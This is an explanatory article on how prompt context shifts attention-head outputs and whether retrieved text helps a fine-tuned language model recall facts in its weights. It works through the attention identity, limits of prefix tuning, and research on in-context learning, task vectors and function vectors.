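# How context changes attention outputs, and whether it brings out facts learned in fine-tuning

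## What does it mean for context to bring out a fact learned in fine-tuning?

A language model can answer a factual question using its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, or its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Developers can add facts to the weights by training the model further on material about a company or a town, and to the prompt by attaching a search system that finds and inserts relevant documents. Some systems do both, which raises the question of whether the added text only supplies its own facts or also helps the model produce facts already in its weights.

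*Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind built at Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods. One of its training examples asks for a gardening service in San Mateo, California, and the training answer names three businesses. Suppose a resident asks the finished system the same question. A search finds posts in which neighbors recommend gardeners, the system adds those posts to the prompt, and the model correctly names the three businesses. The model may have taken the names from the posts, or it may have produced them from its weights, as it would have done without the posts. Context has brought out a learned fact only if the posts helped the model produce names that it had learned but would otherwise have missed.

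### Where a model keeps facts, and how context gets in

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Current models have from 12 to more than 100 layers (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its result back, so later layers can use what an early layer added unless another layer has removed it. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for each possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

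Each layer has an attention part, made up of several attention heads, and a feed-forward part. At a given position, a head compares a "query" vector with "key" vectors from that position and the earlier ones. These comparisons determine how much weight each position gets. The attention output is the weighted average of the positions' "value" vectors. The feed-forward part, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. According to Barolo, MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters. A line of research treats these layers as a memory in which particular input patterns retrieve associated content.

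Attention heads move information between positions and MLP layers do not, so text at the start of a prompt can affect an answer at the end only through attention.

Facts enter the weights through training. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of the weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Whatever the model can state from its weights alone is its parametric knowledge, and a fine-tuned fact is one it first learned in fine-tuning. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the weights unchanged. A search system finds text, called retrieved context, and puts it in the prompt before the question. In-context learning, in the broad sense, is any change in what a model does that comes from text in the prompt and not from a change to its weights. Many researchers use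 the term only for prompts that contain worked examples, but the Nextdoor paper also applies it to retrieved posts.

### The claim and its three links

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 3,000 question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from Nextdoor posts, with ten phrasings of each question. They also trained it on 20,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,500 examples of answering from a supplied post. They then gave the fine-tuned model retrieved posts whenever it answered, and they list three reasons for this: posts carry newer information than the weights, posts can correct mistakes in the training answers, and context helps to "better surface the injected knowledge embedded in the fine-tuned model". They explain the third reason by describing in-context learning as a shift in attention outputs from what they would have been without the context.

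The Nextdoor researchers credit this explanation to a 2023 paper by Liu, Xing and Zou on "in-context vectors". *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) had already derived the algebra for prefix tuning, which places trained vectors, instead of ordinary text, in front of the input. *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration* (2024) also describes in-context learning as "shifting the original output features". Neither derivation involves a fact stored in the weights.

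The Nextdoor paper doesn't test the mechanism either. The model was fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, with the number of passes over the data as the only setting adjusted, and the paper reports no measurements of the model's internals. The model's answers were closer to the training answers with retrieval than without, but this could result from either surfacing facts learned in fine-tuning or copying the retrieved text.

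For the claim to hold, three things have to be true:

1. Context changes attention outputs.
2. The change can reach a fact stored in the weights and lead the model to produce it.
3. This happens reliably for facts learned in fine-tuning.

It follows from the architecture that context changes attention outputs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that context brings out facts learned in fine-tuning. Context affects an answer only through attention, even when the model copies a business name from a post in that context. A shift in attention outputs therefore would not show whether the model had recalled a stored fact.

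Some theoretical work supports the idea that the shift can bring out a stored fact. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang and Nichani (2026) analyze a one-layer transformer whose MLP memory stores triplets of subject, relation and answer. The prompt identifies which piece of stored knowledge the question needs. They prove that fine-tuning leads the model to an attention pattern that makes this identification, and that the number of training samples required grows only polylogarithmically (far more slowly than in proportion) with the number of stored triplets. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar split, in which pretraining supplies the facts and fine-tuning teaches the model to infer from other items in the context which attribute of a subject comes next.

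These results show that context can select among stored facts, but they don't quite match the Nextdoor situation. In both results, the model had the facts before fine-tuning, which taught it how to retrieve them. The Nextdoor situation would require something closer to the reverse, where fine-tuning adds the facts and context brings them out.

Reliability is the most doubtful part, because fine-tuned facts can be oddly hard to retrieve. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught small models fictional capitals through sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". A model trained only on such statements completed the sentence correctly for nearly every country, but almost never gave the capital when the request looked like a list entry, "- Capital of X:". The weights held the fact, but only the first wording reliably retrieved it. Other text in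 the prompt might make up for an awkward question, or it might make no difference.

### Copying, surfacing and recognizing the task

Copying means taking the answer from the context, whether or not the weights also hold it. The easiest way to detect it is to put a false answer in the context. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) does this for 27 kinds of fact. For example, Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, but the relevant context places it in the Americas, while the irrelevant context mentions the Americas in a sentence about heirloom seeds. If the model answers "Americas", the answer came from the prompt, and if it answers "Antarctica", it came from the weights. This method clearly identifies which source the model uses when the two conflict, but it can't show whether true, related text would have made recall easier.

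The Nextdoor paper contains an accidental version of the same test. Its training data included a question about a stolen puppy in Oakland, with the answer that there was no update. The retrieved posts reported that the puppy was home again. Without retrieval, the fine-tuned model repeated its training answer, but with the posts in the prompt it replied that the puppy had been found. It copied this from the posts, which was useful because the answer it had learned in training was wrong. Another of the paper's examples, a request for tree removal near Fremont, was not in the training set. With retrieval, the fine-tuned model named several businesses, but so did the untuned model, which had never trained on Nextdoor data, so the posts were evidently enough to answer that question.

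Surfacing, by contrast, means producing a stored fact because of context that does not state the answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) give an example with facts learned in pretraining. They let Gemini-2.5-Flash reason at length about simple factual questions and extracted the related facts it mentioned. They removed statements that gave the answer away, put the remaining facts in the prompt, and asked again with reasoning switched off. The short list of facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured as the chance that at least one of several sampled answers is right. They call this effect factual priming.

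The experiment's filter removed only statements that explicitly tied the answer to the question, because the researchers judged that deleting every mention of the answer would be too aggressive. The right name could therefore still appear in the list as one candidate among others, and some of the gain may come from the model picking it out. A strict test of surfacing would keep the name out of the context entirely.

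Context can also help by showing what kind of answer the question calls for, even if it contains no information about the particular fact. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition, in which the model uses examples in a prompt to identify a task it already knows, from task learning, in which it learns a new mapping from them. For example, a few movie reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" are enough to indicate sentiment classification, even if the labels are wrong. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two to different attention heads. Removing the recognition heads made task recognition collapse, while removing the learning heads mainly reduced accuracy.

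Both papers are about worked examples, but retrieved posts could plausibly have a similar effect. A thread full of business names indicates that the reply should consist of business names. A model that would otherwise have told the resident to search online might then list local gardeners, which would raise its score. A score that counts words shared with a reference answer, as Nextdoor's did for its training questions, can rise through better phrasing alone.

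### A comparison that tells them apart

An experimenter can separate these effects by asking two models for the same fact under four kinds of context, where only one of the models has learned the fact.

| Context in the prompt | Model taught the fact | Model not taught the fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | What the weights yield unaided | Guessing |
| Unrelated text | Adds any effect of length and format | The same effect without the fact |
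| Related text that omits the answer | Surfacing would appear here | How far the context gives the answer away |
| Text that states the answer | Copying and recall, mixed together | Copying alone |

The two middle rows matter most. If A stands for accuracy, a simple measure of surfacing is

$$S = [A(\text{taught, related}) - A(\text{taught, unrelated})] - [A(\text{untaught, related}) - A(\text{untaught, unrelated})].$$

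Suppose the taught model answers 60% of questions correctly with related context and 45% with unrelated context, while the untaught model answers 8% and 3% correctly. Related context then adds 15 points for the taught model. It also adds 5 points for the untaught model, presumably because the text allows some lucky guesses, so the estimate of surfacing is the remaining 10 points. Facts that the taught model already gives with an empty prompt can't contribute to this estimate, so a test needs a fair number of facts that the model has learned but doesn't give with an empty prompt.

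The untaught model should differ from the fine-tuned model only in lacking the facts. One way to do this is to split the facts in half and fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each half, using the same question formats. Each fact then has one model that learned it and one that did not. Nextdoor's baselines differ from its fine-tuned model in other ways too. The untuned model lacked the local facts, the training in answer style, and the 1,500 examples of answering from a post, and any of these could explain an advantage for the fine-tuned model.

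The evidence suggests that a comparison with unrelated text is useful even when there is one with an empty prompt, because unrelated text can itself change a model's answers. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the words "Let me think." over and over, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, compared with no reasoning. A single repetition helped less, so part of the gain came from length alone. That filler stood where the model's own reasoning would go, which is not where retrieved posts go. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a study of 31 models given context that contradicted what they had memorized, also found that unrelated filler could mimic the effect of coherent supporting text. Rephrasing the question moved the share of memorized answers by as much as 95 percentage points, which is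 a good reason to hold the wording fixed. However, Jang and colleagues put an unrelated 30-token passage in front of their requests and found that the same wordings worked and failed as before. The effect of filler seems to vary with the setup, so each experiment has to measure it.

The filler also needs the same format as the context being tested. For the San Mateo question, a suitable control would be a thread of equal length in which neighbors recommend plumbers in another state. If this thread helps as much as one about San Mateo gardens, the benefit comes from the format.

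Work on memorized text has already used part of this design. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) gave three models the beginnings of 50,000 passages from a public collection of web text. They measured the probability of the next 32 tokens with nothing in front, with the most similar document from a collection of 67,655 in front, and with the least similar one in front. Context moved more passages below their threshold for extraction than above it. The researchers count separately the passages that only the irrelevant document moved above the threshold. An average over all passages would have hidden these gains because the losses were larger, so the comparison has to follow each item. Not every gain should be read as surfacing, because most of the changes occurred in passages that were already close to the threshold. The study also has no model that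 never saw the passages, so some of the continuations may be ones that any competent model would predict.

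## How does added context change the output of an attention head?

An attention output is a weighted average, so adding text to the prompt adds items to that average. The formula that He and colleagues derived gives the exact size and direction of the change and shows what the added context leaves unchanged.

### The identity

Take one head at one position, for example the last token of the question about gardeners in San Mateo. Let $q$ be its query vector there, and let $k_j$ and $v_j$ be the key and value vectors of token $j$. Comparing the query with a key gives a positive score,

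$$a_j = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores (the softmax function) gives attention weights that add up to 1.

Without context, the head averages over the question's own tokens. Call this set $Q$ and the sum of its scores $Z_Q$. The old output is

$$h = \frac{1}{Z_Q}\sum_{j \in Q} a_j v_j .$$

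Now put a set of context tokens $C$ in front of the question, with scores that add up to $Z_C$. As long as the question's tokens keep the same queries, keys and values, their scores stay the same too. The context only adds terms to the top and bottom of the fraction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_{j \in Q} a_j v_j + \sum_{j \in C} a_j v_j}{Z_Q + Z_C}.$$

The first sum in the numerator equals $Z_Q h$, by the definition of $h$. Let $c$ be the output the head would give if it attended to the context alone, so that the other sum equals $Z_C c$. Substituting both gives

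$$h_{\text{new}} = \frac{Z_Q}{Z_Q + Z_C}\,h + \frac{Z_C}{Z_Q + Z_C}\,c = (1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda\,c, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_C}{Z_Q + Z_C}.$$

The context weight λ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the context. Adding the context shifts the head's output by $\lambda(c - h)$, so the output moves in a straight line from $h$ toward $c$ and covers a fraction λ of the distance.

A small example, with single numbers in place of value vectors, makes this concrete.

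| Token | Score | Value | Weight without context | Weight with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question token 1 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| Question token 2 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Context token 1 | 4 | 6 | – | 4/9 |
| Context token 2 | 2 | 0 | – | 2/9 |

The old output is (2 × 0 + 1 × 3) / 3 = 1. Attention over the context alone would give (4 × 6 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 4. The context has 6 of the 9 units of score, so λ is 2/3, and the identity gives 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 4 = 3. Averaging all four tokens directly also gives (0 + 3 + 24 + 0) / 9 = 3. The first question token still has twice the weight of the second, as it did without the context.

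He and colleagues derived the identity for trained prefixes, but it also holds for ordinary text because the algebra doesn't depend on where the added keys and values come from. A prefix's vectors are trained to produce a desired answer, while a retrieved post's vectors are whatever the model's weights compute from a neighbor's words.

A long context can easily dominate the average. If every token had the same score, putting 980 tokens of posts before a 20-token question would make λ equal to 0.98. Real heads score tokens very unevenly, so length alone doesn't determine λ, which varies across heads and positions.

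Since both λ and $c$ depend on the query, the same context shifts different tokens in different ways. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026) built a method on this in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*. They ran question-and-answer pairs through a model with and without a fixed set of worked examples before them, and recorded the difference in attention outputs at each layer. They then fitted a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts this difference from what the heads compute without the examples, and merged the map into the model's weights. With no examples in the prompt, the modified Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 80.7% on 12 classification benchmarks, while the original averaged 73.5% without examples and 78.6% with them. The modified Gemma-2-27b-it averaged 87.3%, while the original averaged 82.2% without examples and 87.9% with them. In-context vectors, the method from the paper that Nextdoor's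 researchers cite for their explanation, add a fixed steering direction instead, and averaged 74.5% on the Llama model.

On these benchmarks, an approximation of the shift improves the model's performance about as much as the examples themselves. The fitted map may work partly because the pairs that Woo and colleagues used to fit it included answers. Classification also only requires choosing among known options, so we can't tell from the averages whether a shift can make the model produce a business name that appears nowhere in the prompt.

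### What context cannot change

Added context reduces the weights of all the question's tokens by the same proportion, so the 2 to 1 ratio in the example stays the same. Each token's weight goes from $a_j/Z_Q$ to $a_j/(Z_Q + Z_C)$, which is the old weight multiplied by $1-\lambda$. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) explain in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that if the inputs to a layer stay the same, no prefix can change which of the question's tokens a head attends to most. For example, if a first-layer head gives "gardening" more weight than "Mateo", no retrieved post can reverse that order in that head. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

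They also proved a limit on the direction of the shift. With a prefix of one vector, $c$ is that vector's value for every question, and the question affects only how far the head's output moves toward it. With a longer prefix, $c$ is a weighted average of several value vectors, and the weights depend on the query. The added term therefore lies in a subspace with at most as many dimensions as the prefix has vectors. Trained prefixes may not use all of these dimensions. When Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2, the first layer divided its attention among the ten vectors in almost the same way for every input.

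The limit on dimensions matters less for retrieved posts than for short prefixes. Each head in BERT-base, an early language model, outputs 64 numbers, so 64 context tokens with linearly independent values span the head's whole output space. He et al. noted the same threshold for prefixes. The rule about relative attention applies at any context length.

To test whether these limits matter in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits, each between 0 and 7, into ascending order. It got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Fine-tuning all the weights achieved 85% accuracy, but training a one-vector prefix achieved 0%. The original model attended to the smallest digits when it began its answer, and full fine-tuning made it attend to the largest instead. The prefix failed because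 it could take attention away from all the digits but couldn't change which ones got the most, so the head still focused on the zeros.

Prefixes did far better when the model had already learned the task. The researchers trained another one-layer model, with four heads, on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to every digit and adding 2 to every digit. The input didn't indicate which task to do, and accuracy on each was around 25%. A one-vector prefix trained for a single task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%.

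Prefixes could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model that had learned the same four tasks, a 12-vector prefix reached 93% accuracy on a new task, sorting a sequence and adding 1 to each digit. But a prefix of the same size reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurs. The counting task isn't especially hard, since a small trained change to the MLP weights of a 4-layer model reached 92% on it, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters reached 0%.

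Petrov and colleagues conclude that context can elicit or combine skills from pretraining but may be unable to teach completely new ones. They hypothesize that a prefix "can bring to the surface latent knowledge present in the pretrained model", which is very close to Nextdoor's claim. In their explanation, the attention layer works on all the tasks in parallel and places the solutions in different parts of the residual stream, and the prefix's bias leads the MLP to select one of them.

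This result is encouraging for surfacing, but the experiment differs from Nextdoor's situation in ways that favor the prefix. The model failed at first because the input left the task ambiguous, and a prefix could fix that by indicating the task. A question asking for a gardener in San Mateo is already fairly clear. The researchers also optimized each prefix for the task they tested, whereas a search engine picks posts for their relevance and has no access to the vectors that would work best. Finally, the prefix elicited a procedure for handling digits, and a model could respond well to cues about which procedure to apply but still fail to produce one particular name.

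### Deeper layers

The rule about relative attention is exact only while the layer's inputs stay fixed. They stay fixed in the first layer because no attention has yet mixed the context into the question's tokens. (If a model adds a code for absolute position to each token, moving the question further along changes these inputs slightly.) Petrov and colleagues checked one first-layer head of Meta's large language model LLaMA. After they rescaled the attention weights to leave out the prefix, the pattern over the text matched the pattern without a prefix. The head's output also matched their formula.

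From the second layer on, the inputs to attention already contain information from the context. Petrov and colleagues worked through a simplified case with two attention layers and nothing in between. Let $b$ be the value vector of a one-vector prefix. After the first layer, the token at position $i$ carries

$$x_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,h_i + \lambda_i\,b .$$

A head in the second layer compares positions $i$ and $j$ by computing $x_i^\top H x_j$, where the matrix $H$ combines its query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

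$$(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,h_i^\top H h_j \;+\; \lambda_j(1-\lambda_i)\,h_i^\top H b \;+\; \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,b^\top H h_j \;+\; \lambda_i\lambda_j\,b^\top H b .$$

The term $h_i^\top H h_j$ is the original comparison, now scaled down. The term $b^\top H h_j$ can reorder attention because it depends on which token the head is comparing against. If $b$ matches tokens that carry place names, "Mateo" gains attention relative to "gardening". So context can change which words of a question a later layer attends to, even though it can't do so in the first layer. Context can't alter $H$, which determines how the head compares tokens, but fine-tuning can alter it directly.

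The identity itself survives in deeper layers if one replaces $h$ with $\tilde{h}$, the head's average over the question's tokens as they now stand, after earlier layers have mixed context into them. The total shift is then

$$h_{\text{new}} - h = (\tilde{h} - h) + \lambda\,(c - \tilde{h}).$$

In the numerical example, suppose earlier layers had evened out the scores of the two question tokens to 1.5 each and changed nothing else. Then $\tilde{h}$ would be 1.5 and the new output about 3.17. Of the total shift of 2.17, 0.5 would come from the changed question tokens and 1.67 from the head's own attention to the context. Comparing a deep layer's outputs with and without context measures these two effects combined.

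Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute the idea that fixed attention patterns explain why prefix tuning works poorly on large models. They trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and plotted the final layer's attention over the real tokens, rescaled to exclude the prefix. The patterns differed substantially from the original model's. The plots cover only a couple of inputs, but the result is what we would expect from the two-layer calculation. The algebra for a single layer is undisputed, and the disagreement is about which limit matters most in deep models.

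Wang and colleagues instead blame the trade-off built into λ. A long prefix takes attention away from the input, but a short one has little effect when the input is long. They compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's internal representations with and without trained prefixes. On a similarity measure where the unchanged model scores 1, the model scored 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors and 0.80 with 64. The same trade-off applies to retrieved posts, which have the most influence in the heads where the question's own tokens keep the smallest share of attention.

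### How much a prompt can do in principle

Several proofs appear to contradict these limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that, with the right trained prompt, can approximate any function from a broad class to a chosen accuracy. Petrov, Torr and Bibi themselves later proved, in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given a suitable prompt.

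These results are consistent with the limits because they show that *some* set of weights exists for which prompts are this powerful, while the sorting experiment tested what a prompt could do with weights that training had already fixed. Petrov (2025) covers both sets of results in a doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, and explains that universality relies on attention's ability to approximate smooth functions and doesn't require any change in attention over the question's content. In terms of the identity, a long prefix can make $c$ vary with the query in almost any way.

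The proofs have limited bearing on models in actual use. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, points out that a prefix guaranteed to exist may still be impossible to find by training. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that, in a model with BERT-base's dimensions, one published construction would need a prompt longer than $10^{10^{640}}$ tokens to memorize two input-output pairs, each two tokens long.

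Meyer and colleagues also proved that, for every transformer, the number of input-output pairs the model can reliably take from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Their proof starts from the fact that, for inputs of bounded size, a small change in the prompt can change the output only by a limited amount. Prompts of a given length can therefore produce only so many distinguishable sets of outputs. The number of possible sets grows much faster with the number of pairs, so most soon become unreachable. This limits how many new answers a prompt can supply, but it is less of a problem for surfacing, where the answer is already in the weights and the prompt only has to pick it out.

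*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that the weights need not be specially chosen, at least in a very simple setting. It proves that a network with one attention layer and random, untrained weights can almost always approximate a given function from a broad class if it is given a suitable prompt. The prompt consists of vectors of the kind usually found by training, rather than words, and is built from sample points of the function. Each prompt vector corresponds to one sample. Its key determines how the attention score falls with the distance between the sample and the query, and its value supplies the function's value at that sample. The head then outputs an average of these known values, with more weight on nearby samples, which is a standard statistical method called kernel regression.

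The construction also raises the scores of the prompt vectors until the query's attention to itself becomes negligible. This pushes λ toward 1, so the head's output is nearly equal to $c$. The output shifts by a large amount to the right answer, even though the network has never learned anything. This is pure copying, since all the information about the function comes from the prompt. The identity describes it as well as it would describe successful recall.

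### Different contexts, same output

The identity applies to both relevant and irrelevant context. Scores are exponentials and therefore always positive, so λ is never exactly zero, and any added text shifts a head's output unless $c$ equals $h$. A thread about plumbers in another state would also shift the outputs for the San Mateo question, though by a different amount and in a different direction. Observing a shift therefore doesn't help distinguish a helpful post from filler.

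We can infer little about the cause of the shift, even from its exact size. In the example, replacing the two context tokens with one that has a score of 6 and a value of 4 would also give an output of 3. So would removing the context and raising the second question token's value from 3 to 9, since (2 × 0 + 1 × 9) / 3 = 3.

Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove a general version of this last point in *One Token Can Be Enough*. Adding the right vector to one existing token's internal representation can give a head exactly the output that an extra prompt token would have given. This requires a direction in which moving the token's representation changes its score but not its value. The proof covers a single layer and holds the other representations fixed. They leave open whether this method could match a prompt's effect on an entire model.

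Some researchers interpret the shift as a form of learning from the context, or as a signal of which task to perform. Both interpretations go beyond the identity, which gives only the change in output, from 1 to 3 in the example. The later layers determine whether that change is an improvement. The model produces a stored business name only if the new vector leads a later part of the network, such as an MLP memory, to retrieve it, and the identity has no term for that retrieval.

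## Does the change in attention output amount to learning from the context?

The shift could reflect task learning, task recognition or both. In task recognition, the model selects something its weights already hold, so context brings out a fine-tuned fact only if some recognition occurs. Most of the evidence comes from prompts made of worked examples, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", rather than from retrieved posts.

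### Gradient descent in a single layer

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how the error depends on each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2023) showed that a simplified attention layer can make the same prediction as a small model trained for one such step on the examples in the prompt.

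The small model is linear, $y = Wx$, and has to fit $N$ example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. Its squared error is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W x_i - y_i\rVert^2 .$$

One step from the starting weights $W_0$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

The prediction for a new input $x$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta W\,x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - W_0 x_i)\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

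Each example contributes the error that the starting weights make on it, multiplied by the dot product of its input with the new input. Attention without the softmax has the same form, since it adds up value vectors multiplied by the dot products of keys and queries. To make the match exact, von Oswald and colleagues put each input and its output in a single token. They chose key and query matrices that pick out the input, a value matrix that computes the error, and an output matrix that multiplies the result by $\eta/N$. (The construction produces the prediction with a minus sign, which a final step reverses.)

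For example, suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the starting weight is 0 and the learning rate is 0.4. The gradient step changes the weight by 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the model predicts 6 for an input of 3. In the attention layer, the values are 2 and 4 and the dot products with the query are 3 and 6. The output is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6.

The researchers then trained a one-layer model of this kind on randomly generated regression problems, rather than setting its weights by hand. Its error matched that of one gradient descent step, even on inputs outside the training range, and its weights matched the construction after rescaling. Deeper models had lower error than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but they closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step.

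Without the softmax, attention is a sum instead of an average. Context then adds to the output without taking weight away from the question's tokens, so the trade-off described by λ disappears. When von Oswald and colleagues restored the softmax and other standard components, the trained models still resembled gradient descent, but less closely.

### Do language models work this way?

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that these results show what some transformer can do but are weak evidence about language models. The regression models were trained only on lists of example pairs, whereas language models pick up in-context learning from predicting ordinary text. The constructed weights are also unrealistic. At LLaMA's dimensions, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, but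 the real matrices are far less sparse. The output matrix contains the factor $\eta/N$, so it would have to change whenever the number of examples changed.

Order is another difference. A gradient step on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues confirmed this for LLaMA-7B on a news classification task, using ten orderings of eight examples. They also found that putting examples in the prompt changed the model's output probabilities differently from gradient descent on the same examples. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

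Dai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that examples in the prompt change a real language model in much the same way as fine-tuning it on them. As part of their evidence, they measured whether the examples and fine-tuning shifted each layer's attention output in the same direction, where a similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Deutch, Magar and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) that the original calculation could give two random shifts a similarity of 0.25, because it rescaled the outputs before subtracting them. Without the rescaling, a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets. Untrained networks with random weights, which can't learn in context, scored between 0.04 and 0.18.

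A second measure, based on changes in attention scores, gave the claim more support. The trained model scored 0.31 on one sentiment dataset and the untrained network scored 0.05, but the untrained network did slightly better on two of the other four datasets. Similarity between two shifts in attention output is therefore poor evidence that they affect the model in the same way.

Deutch and colleagues suggest that the scores are low because examples in the prompt change a layer's output only through earlier layers, while fine-tuning also uses information from later layers, as it works backward from the error in the final answer. They designed a form of gradient descent that updates each layer using only a prediction made from that layer's own output. It raised the average similarity of the attention shifts across six datasets from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

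There is a reply to the objection that the original construction leaves out the softmax. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) presents a proof that relies on rewriting the exponential score as an ordinary dot product between much longer vectors, $\exp(k\cdot q) = \phi(k)\cdot\phi(q)$. For a given query, the output of attention over the context is then

$$c = \Big[\frac{1}{Z_C}\sum_{i} v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top\Big]\phi(q),$$

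where the scaling inside the dot product is left out for simplicity. The part in brackets has the form of a gradient step for a linear model that takes $\phi(q)$ as its input. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) also argues that transformers with softmax attention may classify by gradient descent of this kind.

The softmax is therefore not an obstacle in principle. But the rewriting works for any weights, including random ones, so it can't show that the step reduces the error on the task in the prompt. It also doesn't explain why the order of examples affects language models' outputs, since the sum is the same in any order.

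### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*) looked inside language models for a signal that identifies the task. They gave a model examples followed by a dummy question, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". They copied the model's internal vector at the last arrow, partway through the layers, and called it a task vector. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone, replaced the vector at the arrow with the task vector, and let the remaining layers finish, which is a form of activation patching. The task vector contains no information about corn, so if the model answers "Yellow", the link between corn and yellow must come from its weights.

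Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with the examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a task vector, they reached only 10–20%. The tasks included naming a country's capital, which requires recalling a stored fact. The vector can also outweigh examples in the prompt. When Hendel and colleagues left examples of verbs changing to the past tense in the prompt but inserted a vector from examples of "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

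Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector directly from attention outputs. They first averaged each head's output over many prompts that demonstrated a task. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The heads with the largest effects across tasks form a set $\mathcal{A}$, which has ten members in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs:

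$$v_t = \sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}.$$

Todd and colleagues added this vector to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. On six tasks, again including capitals, this raised accuracy with no examples from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions the model had answered correctly with ten examples in the prompt, but results without this restriction were similar. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow rather than simply pushing the output toward certain words.

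This is strong evidence that changing attention outputs can lead a model to state facts from its weights, since the added vector entirely replaces the text of the examples. In-context vectors are a related method. But the caution about Petrov and colleagues' digit tasks also applies here, because a country name alone, unlike a full question, doesn't specify the task.

#### When they emerge and where they fail

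Task vectors don't appear in every model that learns in context. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on regression problems. When they moved a vector from a prompt with examples to a prompt without any, a three-layer model had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. The model did better when the examples were in the prompt.

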